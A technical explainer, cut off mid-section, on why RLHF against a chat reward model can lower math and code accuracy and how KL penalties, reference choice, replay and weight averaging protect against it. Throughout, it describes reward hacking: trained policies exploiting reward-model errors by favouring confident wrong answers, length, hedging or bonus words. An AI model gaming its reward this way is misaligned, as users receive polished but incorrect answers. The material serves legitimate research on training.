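# Protecting math and code accuracy in RLHF: KL penalties, reference models, pretraining data and weight averaging

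## Why training on a chat reward model can lower math and code accuracy

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the stage of training that turns a language model from a text predictor into an assistant whose answers people like. Developers first train a second network, the reward model, to predict which of two responses a human or AI judge would choose. They then adjust the language model until its responses score well. A general chat reward model covers everyday requests such as advice, summaries and stories. It scores any response to any prompt, but without checking the math or running the code. The score can therefore rise while accuracy on math and code falls.

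Engineers have four main ways to protect against this loss of accuracy. They can penalize the model for drifting from an earlier version of itself, choose that earlier version carefully, mix pretraining text into RLHF, or average the weights from before and after RLHF. Each tends to reduce the reward gained from training.

### From pretraining to reinforcement learning

In pretraining, developers train a network that starts with random weights on trillions of tokens (words and word fragments) to predict each token from the ones before it. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024) point out in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* that this objective reinforces every token equally, whatever its quality. The model picks up any arithmetic or Python it can do at this point from the text. It cannot yet reliably follow a request, because it has only practiced continuing documents. Supervised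 fine-tuning (SFT) teaches it to follow requests by applying the same next-token loss to demonstrations, which are prompts paired with good responses.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, set out the recipe that most later work follows. Their InstructGPT models were versions of OpenAI's GPT-3. A team of about 40 contractors supplied the human input: demonstrations for a supervised set of some 13,000 prompts, and rankings of four to nine responses to each prompt in a reward-model set of 33,000. The reward model then trained on every pair within each ranking, minimizing

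$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$$

Here r is the score, x is the prompt, y_w is the response the contractor ranked higher, and y_l is the one ranked lower. The logistic function σ turns the difference in scores into a probability. Correctness affects this loss only to the extent that it influenced the contractor's ranking.

Reinforcement learning comes last. The language model, from here on the *policy* (a probability distribution over responses to a prompt), writes a response, the reward model scores it, and the algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable. A policy that maximizes the learned score alone may exploit the reward model's errors. For that reason, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, developers usually subtract a penalty:

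$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The policy is π_θ, and π_ref is the *reference policy*, often a frozen copy of the SFT model. KL is a measure of the gap between them, and β, the KL coefficient, sets how much that gap costs. (The expression has a closed-form optimum, which bears on the choice of β.)

Three algorithms recur in this literature. PPO (proximal policy optimization) trains an extra network to estimate how well a response will score, reinforces tokens that lead to a higher score than estimated, and clips each update to limit how far one batch can move the policy. GRPO (group relative policy optimization) samples several responses to the same prompt and compares each score with the group's average, instead of training an extra network. DPO (direct preference optimization) trains on a fixed set of ranked pairs,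 without a separate reward model or fresh samples, and shifts probability from the rejected response to the preferred one, relative to the reference model.

### The tests and the alignment tax

Most of the evidence on math and code comes from four tests. GSM8K has grade-school word problems with numerical answers. MATH-500 has 500 competition problems from the MATH collection, and OlympiadBench has even harder ones. HumanEval runs unit tests on short Python functions that the model writes.

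Older RLHF studies relied more on reading tests. In SQuAD, the answer to each question lies in a given passage. DROP questions are also about a passage, but they often require counting or a small calculation with its figures. This makes DROP the closest of the older tests to math, though not very close. The usual score for both is F1, which measures word overlap with a reference answer and so gives partial credit.

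The *alignment tax* is the loss on capability tests that comes with training for human preference. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) describes it as a general worry about aligned models. Its measurements are for a prompt that asks for helpful, honest and harmless behavior, not for RLHF. On two Python tests, one of them HumanEval, the prompt made smaller models significantly worse and models of 13 and 52 billion parameters noticeably better.

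Ouyang and colleagues found the tax in RLHF. After PPO, their models did worse than the original GPT-3 on SQuAD, DROP, a sentence-completion test and French-to-English translation. Because GPT-3 was the baseline, their figure includes any loss from supervised fine-tuning. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, compared the model after RLHF with the fine-tuned model just before it, so their figure covers only the reinforcement learning step. The same model could show a tax on one measure and none on the other. Neither group tested for the tax on math or code; Lin and colleagues used common-sense questions, reading and translation.

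RLHF does not always lower accuracy either. Wang and colleagues summarize a 2022 Anthropic study in which RLHF lowered small models' scores on standard benchmarks but raised those of the 13- and 52-billion-parameter models on nearly all of them. In that study, RLHF also raised the HumanEval scores of models already fine-tuned on Python. An explanation therefore has to cover why accuracy falls in some runs and not in others, and it helps to separate two mechanisms that a single accuracy figure combines.

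### Misranking: the reward model scores a wrong answer higher

In a made-up example, the prompt is 17 × 24. One sampled response gives only the correct answer, 408. Another splits 24 into 20 and 4, works in numbered steps, gets 340 and then 58 (it should be 68), and ends with 398 in bold. Suppose the reward model scores the first response 1.4 and the second 2.1. By the logistic formula above, that gap of 0.7 corresponds to a predicted 67% chance that a human would choose the wrong answer.

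GRPO subtracts the group's mean score from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. With only these two responses in the group, the mean is 1.75 and the standard deviation is 0.35, so the wrong answer gets an advantage of +1 and the right one gets −1. The update makes every token of the wrong response more probable, including the false 58. Over many such prompts, the policy's layout improves and its reward rises, but its arithmetic gets worse on the same kind of prompt it is training on.

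There is little direct evidence of how often this happens, but there are reasons to expect some of it. Ouyang and colleagues' contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and the reward models predicted the choices of the contractors they had trained on about 72% of the time. Code was a tiny minority of the data, and contractors had general instructions to skip items they lacked the expertise to judge. The best-documented distortion in InstructGPT is stylistic. When asked what happens to a pumpkin hit by a fast cannonball, the largest model replied that nobody could accurately predict it. The researchers suspected, but did not test, that their instruction to reward epistemic humility had taught the reward model to favor hedging, which is a less serious fault than getting a calculation wrong.

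A newer reward model does not look much more reliable on this point. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026), from Meituan and Nanyang Technological University, compared its chat reward model with a separate rater, GPT-5.6 Sol, which judged instruction following and correctness without seeing the reward model's scores. Across 240 responses to chat prompts, the two agreed on 74.8% of the pairs that were not ties. The rater also makes mistakes, so the disagreements are not all errors by the reward model.

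### Spillover: chat training changes answers to math prompts

A language model uses the same weights for every subject, so training it on chat prompts can also change how it answers math problems. Suppose a training prompt asks how often to water a fern, and the highest-scoring responses are brief and go straight to a recommendation. The update strengthens whatever in the weights produces brief, direct answers. When a user later asks a competition problem that needs a page of working, the model immediately gives a wrong number. A reward model that was better at judging math would not have prevented this error, because the training included no math answers for it to score.

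The same team measured this kind of effect. They trained Qwen3 models of three sizes on math with GRPO for 200 steps, then on chat prompts for another 600 steps (800 for the smallest). The unprotected runs had no KL penalty and no math data in the chat stage. The table gives accuracy in percent before and after that stage, alongside the average score from the chat reward model.

| Model | MATH-500 | OlympiadBench | Chat reward |
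|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 70.80 → 6.25 | 34.46 → 3.65 | −12.90 → 73.98 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 83.60 → 64.00 | 47.40 → 22.31 | −8.85 → 37.45 |
| Qwen3-4B | 91.37 → 85.90 | 57.62 → 39.02 | −5.12 → 49.09 |

The drop in accuracy shrinks as the models grow, which fits the Anthropic result, although 4 billion parameters is still small and even that model lost almost a third of its OlympiadBench score. Some of the measured drop may reflect lost formatting rather than lost skill. The math prompt tells the model to put its final answer in a box, and the team scored by exact match, so a model that stopped boxing its answers could fail problems it can still solve. Both kinds of failure affect a user who relies on an automatic checker in much the same way, but lost formatting is probably much easier to repair.

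A protection can reduce misranking but do little about spillover, or the reverse. If a developer replaces the reward model on math prompts with a program that checks the final answer, misranking disappears on those prompts, but training on chat prompts still changes the shared weights. Replaying old math data during chat training preserves the math skill but doesn't correct the reward model's scores.

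It is disputed whether the ordinary KL penalty protects math and code accuracy. Developers compute it on the prompts they are training on, so it directly restrains a policy that chases a flawed score on those prompts. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* that it misses forgetting on the old task's prompts, where it isn't computed. In their experiments with vision-language models, GRPO's KL term did not reduce forgetting and slowed the learning of new tasks.

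*RL's Razor* (2025) seems to contradict this. It reports that the KL divergence from the starting model, measured on the *new* task, reliably predicts how much a model forgets, and the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the fit as R² = 0.96. Both findings can hold, because a quantity can predict forgetting across runs without being a good one to penalize. Luo and colleagues also accept new-task KL as a reasonable proxy when the old and new prompts are similar, but everyday chat and olympiad problems are probably not similar enough.

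### Reverse and forward KL

KL divergence is not symmetric, so "the gap between policy and reference" can mean two different numbers. *Reverse KL* averages over responses that the policy writes:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}\right]$$

*Forward KL* averages over responses that the reference writes:

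$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\|\pi_\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}{\pi_\theta(y|x)}\right]$$

If the reference solves a certain equation by factoring half the time and by the quadratic formula the other half, and the trained policy factors 99% of the time, reverse KL is 0.64 and forward KL is 1.61 (in natural logarithms). If instead the reference factors 99% of the time and the policy half the time, reverse KL is 1.61 and forward KL is 0.64. Forward KL most heavily penalizes abandoning something the reference used to do, while reverse KL most heavily penalizes starting something the reference hardly ever did, and becomes infinite if the reference would never have done it. Wang and colleagues give this as the reason reverse KL guards against degenerate text that happens to score well.

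The RLHF objective above uses a reverse KL penalty, which is convenient because training already produces the policy's own responses. Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning minimize a forward KL, with the training text as the reference. Forward KL looks like the more natural choice for keeping old math skills, since the danger is that the policy drops solutions it used to find. But it requires samples from the reference, which the developer has to generate beforehand.

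### Where each protection acts

| Protection | Where it acts | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| KL penalty (β) | The reward: it lowers the score of responses that the reference finds improbable | A frozen reference model in memory throughout training; a value for β |
| Choice of reference policy | The model from which the penalty measures drift | A better anchor than the default, such as a checkpoint strong in math, and prompts on which to compare the two |
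| Old data in training (PPO-ptx, replay) | The training data: an extra loss on pretraining text or old-task examples | That data, or samples from the model before RLHF; extra computation |
| Weight averaging (α) | The finished weights | The checkpoints from before and after RLHF; test runs to pick α |

Some of these needs take more memory or time than they appear to. RLHF with PPO already keeps four models in memory: the policy, the reference, the reward model and the network that estimates scores. Keeping the policy close to its old answers on math prompts requires generating long math responses during chat training. In the Meituan and Nanyang team's experiments, this lengthened the first training step for the 0.6-billion-parameter model from 205 seconds to between 293 and 323 seconds.

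Pretraining data is often unavailable, because many developers release a model's weights but not the text it was pretrained on. Lin and colleagues chose OpenLLaMA-3B partly because its pretraining data is public, but a replay set four times the size of their RLHF data covered only about 0.01% of the pretraining set.

Text that the model generated before the new training can sometimes replace the original training data. In *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026), a transformer with 2 million parameters learned addition, reversal, sorting and modular addition one after another, and replaying its own earlier outputs fully preserved the old tasks. Replay is unlikely to work as well for a chat model, which has thousands of skills to keep. Weight averaging needs no extra data during training and no extra model in memory, and a developer can still try it after a run has finished, but must score several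 values of the averaging weight α on both the reward model and the capability tests.

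## How accuracy moves as the reward-model score rises

Training a policy against a learned reward model without protection usually raises the reward-model score for as long as training lasts. The quality that the score is meant to measure often rises at first too, then falls. Math accuracy need not follow either curve. It falls steeply in some runs and rises a little in others, depending on the size of the model, the length of the run and how good the model was at math when the run began.

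### The overoptimization curve

Asking people to judge thousands of responses at every stage of a run is expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a model instead. They treated the score from InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the truth and called it the *gold reward*. They took 100,000 pairs of responses, labeled the one with the higher gold score in each pair as better, and trained a series of smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. Each small model was an imperfect copy of the gold model, much as an ordinary reward model is of its human judges. They then trained GPT-3 policies, mostly with 1.2 billion parameters, by PPO against the small models with the KL penalty set to zero, and tracked both the small model's score and the gold score.

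The proxy reward kept rising. The gold reward rose, peaked and fell, and its path fitted a simple formula:

$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\log d),\qquad d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{init}})}$$

R is the gain in gold reward over the starting policy π_init, and d measures how far the policy has moved from π_init. The constant a sets how much true quality the policy gains per unit of distance early on, and b sets how quickly the reward model's errors reduce that gain. This report uses a and b in place of the paper's α and β, which would clash with the KL coefficient. The formula breaks down very close to d = 0, where its slope becomes infinite.

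The gain peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1), where its derivative is zero, and falls back to zero at d = e^(a/b), about 2.7 times as far. Because d is the square root of the KL, the KL where the gain returns to zero is about 7.4 times the KL at the peak. With made-up values of a = 1 and b = 0.5, the gold reward peaks at a KL of about 7.4 with a gain of 1.36, and the gain is back to zero at a KL of about 55.

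A larger reward model left a almost unchanged but lowered b. In the made-up example, lowering b to 0.4 moves the peak from a KL of 7.4 to 20 and raises the best gain to 1.79. More preference data also helped, although with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. A stopping point that worked with one reward model is therefore a poor guide to the next. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) studies how the KL a developer allows should vary with the number of comparisons used to train the reward model.

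Gao and colleagues offer an explanation for the downturn. If the proxy score is the gold score plus independent random noise, choosing responses with high proxy scores partly selects for high noise, so true quality grows more slowly than the score. If the noise varies as much as the gold score does, true quality rises by only half a point for each point of proxy score. Noise of this kind slows the growth in true quality but can't make it fall. True quality falls only if the policy reaches responses unlike any that the reward model trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model will go on favoring length past the point where it helps. The researchers think this second effect caused most of the decline, though they did not test it separately.

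The same shape appears without PPO or a synthetic judge. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the same formula to DPO and related methods, using GPT-4's judgments instead of the gold reward, with half the error of a quadratic curve.

These curves are only indirect evidence about math and code accuracy. The gold reward is a preference score from a model that does not check arithmetic, so a policy's accuracy could peak well before or well after its gold reward does. The curves also don't show how training affects tasks outside the training mix, because the researchers measured quality on the same broad mix of instructions that they trained on.

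### Qwen3 trained on chat without a KL penalty

*Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, from Meituan and Nanyang Technological University, measures this more directly. The paper mainly compares KL penalties, with a run without one as a baseline.

The team started from Qwen3 models in thinking mode, which write out their reasoning before answering, and allowed up to 8,192 tokens per response. The math stage used 50,000 problems from Nemotron-Math-v2, a public collection. The chat stage used 7,544 prompts from WildChat, a set of real conversations with ChatGPT. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, an openly available chat reward model, scored the responses. Each step sampled eight responses to each of 64 prompts, so 600 steps covered the chat prompts about five times, and the smallest model's 800 steps covered them nearly seven times.

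The team then tested each model on 1,000 held-out problems from the math collection and on MATH-500 and OlympiadBench, averaging over eight attempts per problem. The chat score is the average score the same Skywork model gave on 250 held-out chat prompts, so it is a proxy reward, not an independent measure of chat quality. Accuracy in the table is in percent, and the last two columns are calculated from the paper's scores by subtraction and division.

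| Model | Held-out math set | Average of three math tests | Relative drop in the average | Gain in chat reward | Accuracy points lost per reward point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 32.46 → 2.44 | 45.91 → 4.11 | 91.0% | 86.88 | 0.48 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 44.67 → 18.77 | 58.56 → 35.03 | 40.2% | 46.30 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3-4B | 60.27 → 43.09 | 69.75 → 56.00 | 19.7% | 54.21 | 0.25 |

The paper reports that the 0.6-billion-parameter model's math score deteriorated substantially over the run while its chat score climbed. It mentions no early rise in math like the one in the gold reward. That makes sense if the cause is spillover, since chat prompts give the policy little training signal to improve at math.

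The rising chat reward isn't very good evidence of better chat either. The separate GPT-5.6 Sol ratings had a rank correlation of only 0.40 with the reward model's scores. The paper also prints one protected run's answer to a question about humanity's most pressing problems. The Skywork model scored it 39.0, far above the average score of −12.90 before chat training. The answer states that the European Union's Green Deal aims for 55% renewables by 2030, but 55% is the EU's target for cutting greenhouse gas emissions.

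### Lost formatting or lost reasoning

Unboxed answers could explain part of the 0.6-billion-parameter model's fall from 70.80 to 6.25 on MATH-500. The paper does not report how many answers were unboxed or how long the model's working was after chat training, but the model's scores on easier and harder tests offer some evidence.

If a model leaves 90% of its answers unboxed, it should lose about 90% of its score on every test, easy or hard. If it cuts its reasoning short, it should lose more on the hard tests, where reasoning matters most. The next table shows the share of its original score that each model kept.

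| Model | MATH-500 | OlympiadBench | Held-out math set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 9% | 11% | 8% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 77% | 47% | 42% |
| Qwen3-4B | 94% | 68% | 71% |

The two larger models kept most of their MATH-500 score but lost much more on the harder sets. Lost formatting can't easily explain that difference, so these models probably did reason worse. The smallest model (0.6B) lost almost the same share on every set, which fits lost formatting but also fits a complete breakdown in its math responses. Lost formatting may therefore account for a sizable part of its collapse, but the scores alone aren't enough to tell how much.

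Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025), in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, give independent evidence that chat reward models erode this sort of formatting. They trained models of 7 and 8 billion parameters against the same Skywork reward model, on almost the same chat prompts. They also ran IFEval, which checks by program whether a response obeys simple instructions such as avoiding commas. "Put your final answer in a box" is an instruction of this type. GRPO lowered the IFEval score in seven of their eight comparisons. The score of the thinking version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fell from 72.3 to 57.1 in 120 steps. The researchers attribute the drops to the reward model's difficulty in judging whether a response obeys such instructions.

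The evidence on shortened reasoning is more mixed. Math responses are much longer than chat responses. When the Meituan and Nanyang team added math prompts to the chat batches, making up a fifth of the total, the average response in the first step went from 929 tokens to roughly 1,800 or more. The reward model tended to give longer responses lower scores, with a correlation of −0.34 across the team's 240 rated chat responses. A policy that learned brevity from these scores would do badly on problems that need pages of work. But Bhaskar and colleagues found that training against the same reward model made chat answers about 170 words longer, so the pressure toward brevity may be weak, or specific to the smaller models.

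A developer with the saved responses could answer the question with little work by counting the boxed answers, rescoring the responses with a grader that accepts unboxed answers, and comparing the length of the working before and after.

### Why larger models lose less

Part of the apparent effect of model size comes from unequal training lengths. The team trained the smallest model for longer because it learned chat more slowly, and its reward rose almost twice as much as the 1.7-billion-parameter model's. Per point of chat reward, the two lost accuracy at nearly the same rate, though the smallest model's true rate may have been higher early on, since accuracy close to zero can't fall much further. The 1.7-billion and 4-billion-parameter models both trained for 600 steps, and the larger one gained more reward and lost a little over half as much accuracy. The paper gives one figure for each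 model and test, with no spread across repeated runs, so this comparison rests on one run of each model.

Larger policies do not seem to overoptimize a flawed reward model any less than smaller ones. Gao and colleagues trained policies of only two sizes, 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, against the same small reward model. The larger policy started from a higher gold score and gained less, but both peaked at almost the same KL, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was nearly the same. If the result holds more widely, larger models probably keep more of their math accuracy because they suffer less from spillover, not because they overoptimize less.

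A possible reason is that a small network has fewer ways to raise its reward. It may learn one change for every reply, such as a new tone or length, while a larger network can learn to answer chat and math prompts differently. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* provides some support, finding that smaller models relied more heavily on simple features such as length. None of these studies tested this explanation on math.

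Bhaskar and colleagues' 7- and 8-billion-parameter models fit the trend, and so does the 2022 Anthropic study by Bai and colleagues. But Gao and colleagues point out that the Anthropic team enlarged the reward model along with the policy. A larger reward model postpones the downturn, so some of the gains of the 13- and 52-billion-parameter models may come from the reward model. The Qwen3 runs avoid this problem because all three sizes trained against the same 8-billion-parameter reward model.

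There is much less evidence for code. Neither the Meituan and Nanyang team nor Bhaskar and colleagues tested it. The remaining evidence is Anthropic's finding that RLHF raised HumanEval scores for models fine-tuned on Python just beforehand. This is encouraging, but it comes from one lab in 2022, and the fine-tuning may have made those models less likely to lose their coding skill than a general model would be.

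### Runs in which math accuracy rose

Bhaskar and colleagues also measured accuracy on MATH-500 and got the opposite result from the Qwen3 runs. They first fine-tuned each model on about 6,000 prompts with responses from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, then ran 120 steps of reinforcement learning on chat prompts. They did this twice for each model, once with direct answers and once with written-out thinking. Each cell below gives the figure for direct answers first.

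| Starting model | MATH-500 as released | After supervised fine-tuning | After GRPO on chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (base) | not given | 13.0 / 18.8 | 18.8 / 19.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B (base) | not given | 60.8 / 63.0 | 65.0 / 64.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 45.2 | 28.8 / 40.6 | 50.6 / 45.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 74.6 | 54.0 / 62.6 | 65.8 / 65.0 |

Accuracy rose after GRPO in all eight comparisons, and in all sixteen PPO and DPO runs as well. But the gain depends on the baseline. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with direct answers, supervised fine-tuning lowered accuracy by 20.6 points, and reinforcement learning with the chat reward recovered 11.8 of them, which left the model 8.8 points below the one Alibaba released.

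Several differences could explain why chat training helped here but hurt the Qwen3 models, and no experiment separates them. These runs used larger models, made one pass through the prompts instead of five to seven, and included a small KL penalty (coefficient 0.001). The starting points also differed, which may matter more. Fine-tuning on a few thousand new examples had just lowered these models' math scores, so reinforcement learning could recover skills that were still in the weights. The Qwen3 models went into chat training straight from 200 steps of math practice and were probably near their best, so they had little to recover and more room to get worse.

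Not every test with a checkable answer improved. Scores on ZebraLogic, a set of logic-grid puzzles, fell after GRPO in six of the eight comparisons, though from a very low base of 6 to 11%. The choice of reward model also mattered a great deal. When the researchers trained the thinking version of Llama-3.1-8B with a newer Skywork reward model, its average chat score was higher than with the old one (39.0 against 35.4). But its score on MMLU-Redux, a general-knowledge exam, fell to 47.7, compared with 61.7 with the old reward model and 61.1 before reinforcement learning.

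### Different skills peak at different times

The rise and fall also appears at a scale much closer to commercial training. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe PPO runs at ByteDance on models of about 25 and 150 billion parameters. In their first attempt, they added five million new prompts to an existing one million. The average test score peaked near step 3,500 at 37.7, which only equalled the score from the original million prompts, and then declined.

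The team examined the rewards to find the reason. Their main reward model scored each response against a reference answer from 0 to 1, with 0.5 meaning equally good. Responses to about 90% of the new prompts scored above 0.5, but when the team read them, many of the high-scoring ones were worse than the references. The highest-scoring responses exploited the reward model most blatantly.

On math the paper contradicts itself. One passage has math rising and then falling, along with creative writing and instruction following, while another has math and coding scores improving steadily throughout. A later breakdown by type of reward probably explains the conflict:

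| What scored the response | How test scores moved |
|---|---|
| A program, for example one that runs unit tests | Rose throughout training |
| A reward model that could see the correct answer | Rose until about step 2,800 |
| A conventional reward model, or one comparing against a sampled response | Rose until about step 2,100, then fell |

Code was mostly in the first row and math mostly in the second, which would explain why coding improved throughout while math leveled off or slipped late in the run. In a run on the original prompts alone, however, coding scores plateaued. The score that peaked at step 3,500 is an average over skills that stopped improving at different times, so a developer who watched only that average would have missed the ones that stopped earlier.

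The team responded by changing the prompts. They kept only the 10% of new prompts with the lowest reward scores, reasoning that these were the hardest to exploit. They also trained on code alone at first, then added math, and finally the general prompts. On the smaller model, this order raised coding above the plateau of the original-prompts run within 1,000 steps. On the large model and the harder of two test sets, selecting prompts this way raised the science and math score from 28.0 to 30.8 and coding from 48.5 to 49.5. Adding the new training order raised them to 31.9 and 50.7. Human graders also preferred the new model on science and math by 3.9 points (p = 0.04) and on coding by 3.8, but the coding result was not statistically significant (p = 0.12). These modest gains come from runs in which math and code had verifiable or near-verifiable rewards. With only a chat reward model, math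 would belong in the last row of the table.

### What to plot

Papers often plot test scores against training steps, which are a poor unit because the amount a policy changes per step depends on the learning rate, the batch size and any penalty. Gao and colleagues found that without a KL penalty, KL from the starting policy grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so doubling the steps roughly quadruples the KL.

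Change can also be sudden. As a test, Bhaskar and colleagues added a reward bonus for any response containing the word "absolutely". In the model that gave direct answers, the share of responses containing it was 3% at the start and at step 40, 19% at step 70, and 95% at step 100. A developer who checked only at step 40 and at the end would not know when the problem began. Shen and colleagues tested a checkpoint every 100 steps, which is reasonable for a run of 4,000 steps but much too coarse for one of 120.

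A more useful graph plots accuracy against the gain in chat reward, with a point for each checkpoint, so that protected and unprotected runs can be compared at the same gain. In a made-up example, a protected model ends with 60% accuracy and a reward gain of 20, while an unprotected one ends with 56% and a gain of 54. The protected model has the higher final accuracy, but if the unprotected model still had 65% when its gain was 20, stopping its training there would have worked better than the protection. Lin and colleagues draw similar curves, with forgetting on one axis, for weight averaging and competing methods.

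The horizontal axis should show the gain in reward-model score rather than the raw score, because a reward model's zero point is arbitrary. Even gains can only be compared between runs that used the same reward model.

Accuracy can be plotted against KL instead of reward-model score. KL works well for comparing runs that use the same algorithm, but algorithms differ greatly in how much KL they need for the same improvement. Gao and colleagues found that PPO needed far more than best-of-n sampling, which draws several responses and keeps the one with the highest score. The two methods looked much more alike when plotted against proxy reward. To track math and code accuracy, it makes sense to measure KL on math and code prompts as well as chat prompts.

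For the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the Meituan and Nanyang team published curves of chat reward and math accuracy throughout chat training, from which a reader could plot accuracy against reward. For the two larger models, they published only the scores at the start and end. Those models' loss rates of 0.51 and 0.25 points are averages over whole runs, so we can't tell from them whether stopping at half the reward gain would have prevented half the accuracy loss or nearly all of it.

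## The size of the KL penalty

A developer who sees math accuracy fall as the chat reward rises can raise β, the KL coefficient, to hold the policy closer to its reference. A short formula gives the effect on prompts where training computes the penalty. A larger β reduces both the harm from the reward model's wrong rankings and the improvement from its correct ones. Chat training often includes no math or code prompts, so the formula doesn't guarantee any effect on them.

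### The penalty on each token

The KL penalty is an average over responses, but training applies it to one sampled response at a time. A response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the logarithm turns the penalty into a sum. The policy is trying to maximize

$$r(x,y)-\beta\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\,|\,x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\,|\,x,y_{<t})}$$

Here y_t is the t-th token, y_{<t} denotes the tokens before it, and T is the response length. The reward model scores the complete response once, while the penalty applies to every token. If the reference gave a token a probability of 0.2 and the policy now gives it 0.6, that token adds β log 3 to the penalty, or about 0.022 at the default β of 0.02 that Ouyang and colleagues used for InstructGPT. A token that has become less probable subtracts a small amount from the penalty.

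The value of β means little by itself. If a developer multiplies every reward by ten, β must also be ten times larger to keep the same balance between reward and penalty. Code that averages the log ratios over tokens instead of summing them makes the penalty on a 1,000-token response 1,000 times weaker at the same β. GRPO divides rewards by the group's standard deviation, so the strength of the penalty relative to the original rewards changes from prompt to prompt. InstructGPT's 0.02 and the 0.001 that Bhaskar and colleagues used with another reward model can't be compared directly.

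### The policy that maximizes the penalized reward

Take a single prompt, and suppose the policy could give each response any probability. Adding a sliver of probability to response y changes the objective at the rate r(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) − β. At the optimum this rate must be equal for all responses, because otherwise shifting probability from a response with a lower rate to one with a higher rate would still improve the objective. Setting the rate to a constant and solving for π(y) gives

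$$\pi^*(y|x)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. The best policy is the reference, reweighted toward high-scoring responses. Gao and colleagues cite work that treats this as Bayesian inference: the reference is the prior, the reward acts as evidence, and a small β amounts to treating that evidence as very strong.

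In the earlier multiplication example, the wrong answer 398 scored 0.7 higher than the correct 408. With β = 0.5, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the wrong response against the right one by e^1.4, or about 4.

### From a reward gap to accuracy

Suppose that every right answer to a problem scores Δ more than every wrong one, with Δ negative if the reward model prefers wrong answers. Let q be the reference's accuracy on the problem and p the accuracy of the optimal policy. Adding up the formula over the right answers and then over the wrong ones, and dividing, cancels Z:

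$$\frac{p}{1-p}=\frac{q}{1-q}\;e^{\Delta/\beta}$$

At the penalized optimum, the odds of a right answer are the reference model's odds times exp(Δ/β). The table shows the result for a reference model that is right 80% of the time (odds of 4 to 1).

| β | Accuracy if Δ = −0.5 | Accuracy if Δ = +0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 76% | 84% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 92% |
| 0.1 | 3% | 99.8% |

A large β keeps accuracy near 80% in both columns. The penalty depends only on how far the policy has moved, so it limits improvements as well as losses in accuracy. A developer who raises β to protect one kind of problem therefore gives up some improvement on the others.

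The KL penalty also gives less protection on problems that the reference model solved less reliably. With Δ = −0.5 and β = 0.5, accuracy drops from 99% to 97% on a problem that the reference almost always solves, but from 20% to 8% on one that it usually fails.

A small KL is enough to destroy the policy's accuracy on this problem. Falling from 80% to 3% in the table takes 1.45 nats (the unit of KL with natural logarithms), and never giving the right answer takes log 5, about 1.61. By the formula that Gao and colleagues use, best-of-n sampling has a KL of log n − (n−1)/n, which reaches 1.64 at n = 13. Picking the best-scoring of 13 responses therefore uses enough KL to eliminate the right answer, and PPO typically uses far more KL than best-of-n. Gao and colleagues warn more generally that small but well-targeted changes can alter a policy's behavior substantially with little KL.

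Real scores vary among right answers and among wrong ones. The multiplier is then the average of e^{r/β} over the reference's right answers, divided by the same average over its wrong answers. At small β, the highest scores dominate each average. In a made-up example, every right answer scores 1, while 90% of wrong answers score 0 and the other 10%, which are long and confident, score 1.5. Right answers score 0.85 higher on average. If the reference's accuracy is 80%, the optimal policy's accuracy is 86% at β = 2 and 91% at β = 0.5, but only 21% at β = 0.1. A reward model that prefers right answers on average can therefore still push accuracy far below the reference's when the penalty is weak enough. This rise and fall resembles the overoptimization curve.

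### The correctness gap

*Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* includes a theorem about the case in which the reward is always on the side of the right answer. A correct response scores 1, an incorrect one scores 0, and training computes the reward and the penalty on the same prompts. The optimal accuracies are

$$p_{\mathrm{reverse}}=\sigma\!\left(\log\frac{q}{1-q}+\frac{1}{\beta}\right),\qquad p_{\mathrm{forward}}=\frac{1-\beta+\sqrt{(\beta-1)^2+4\beta q}}{2}$$

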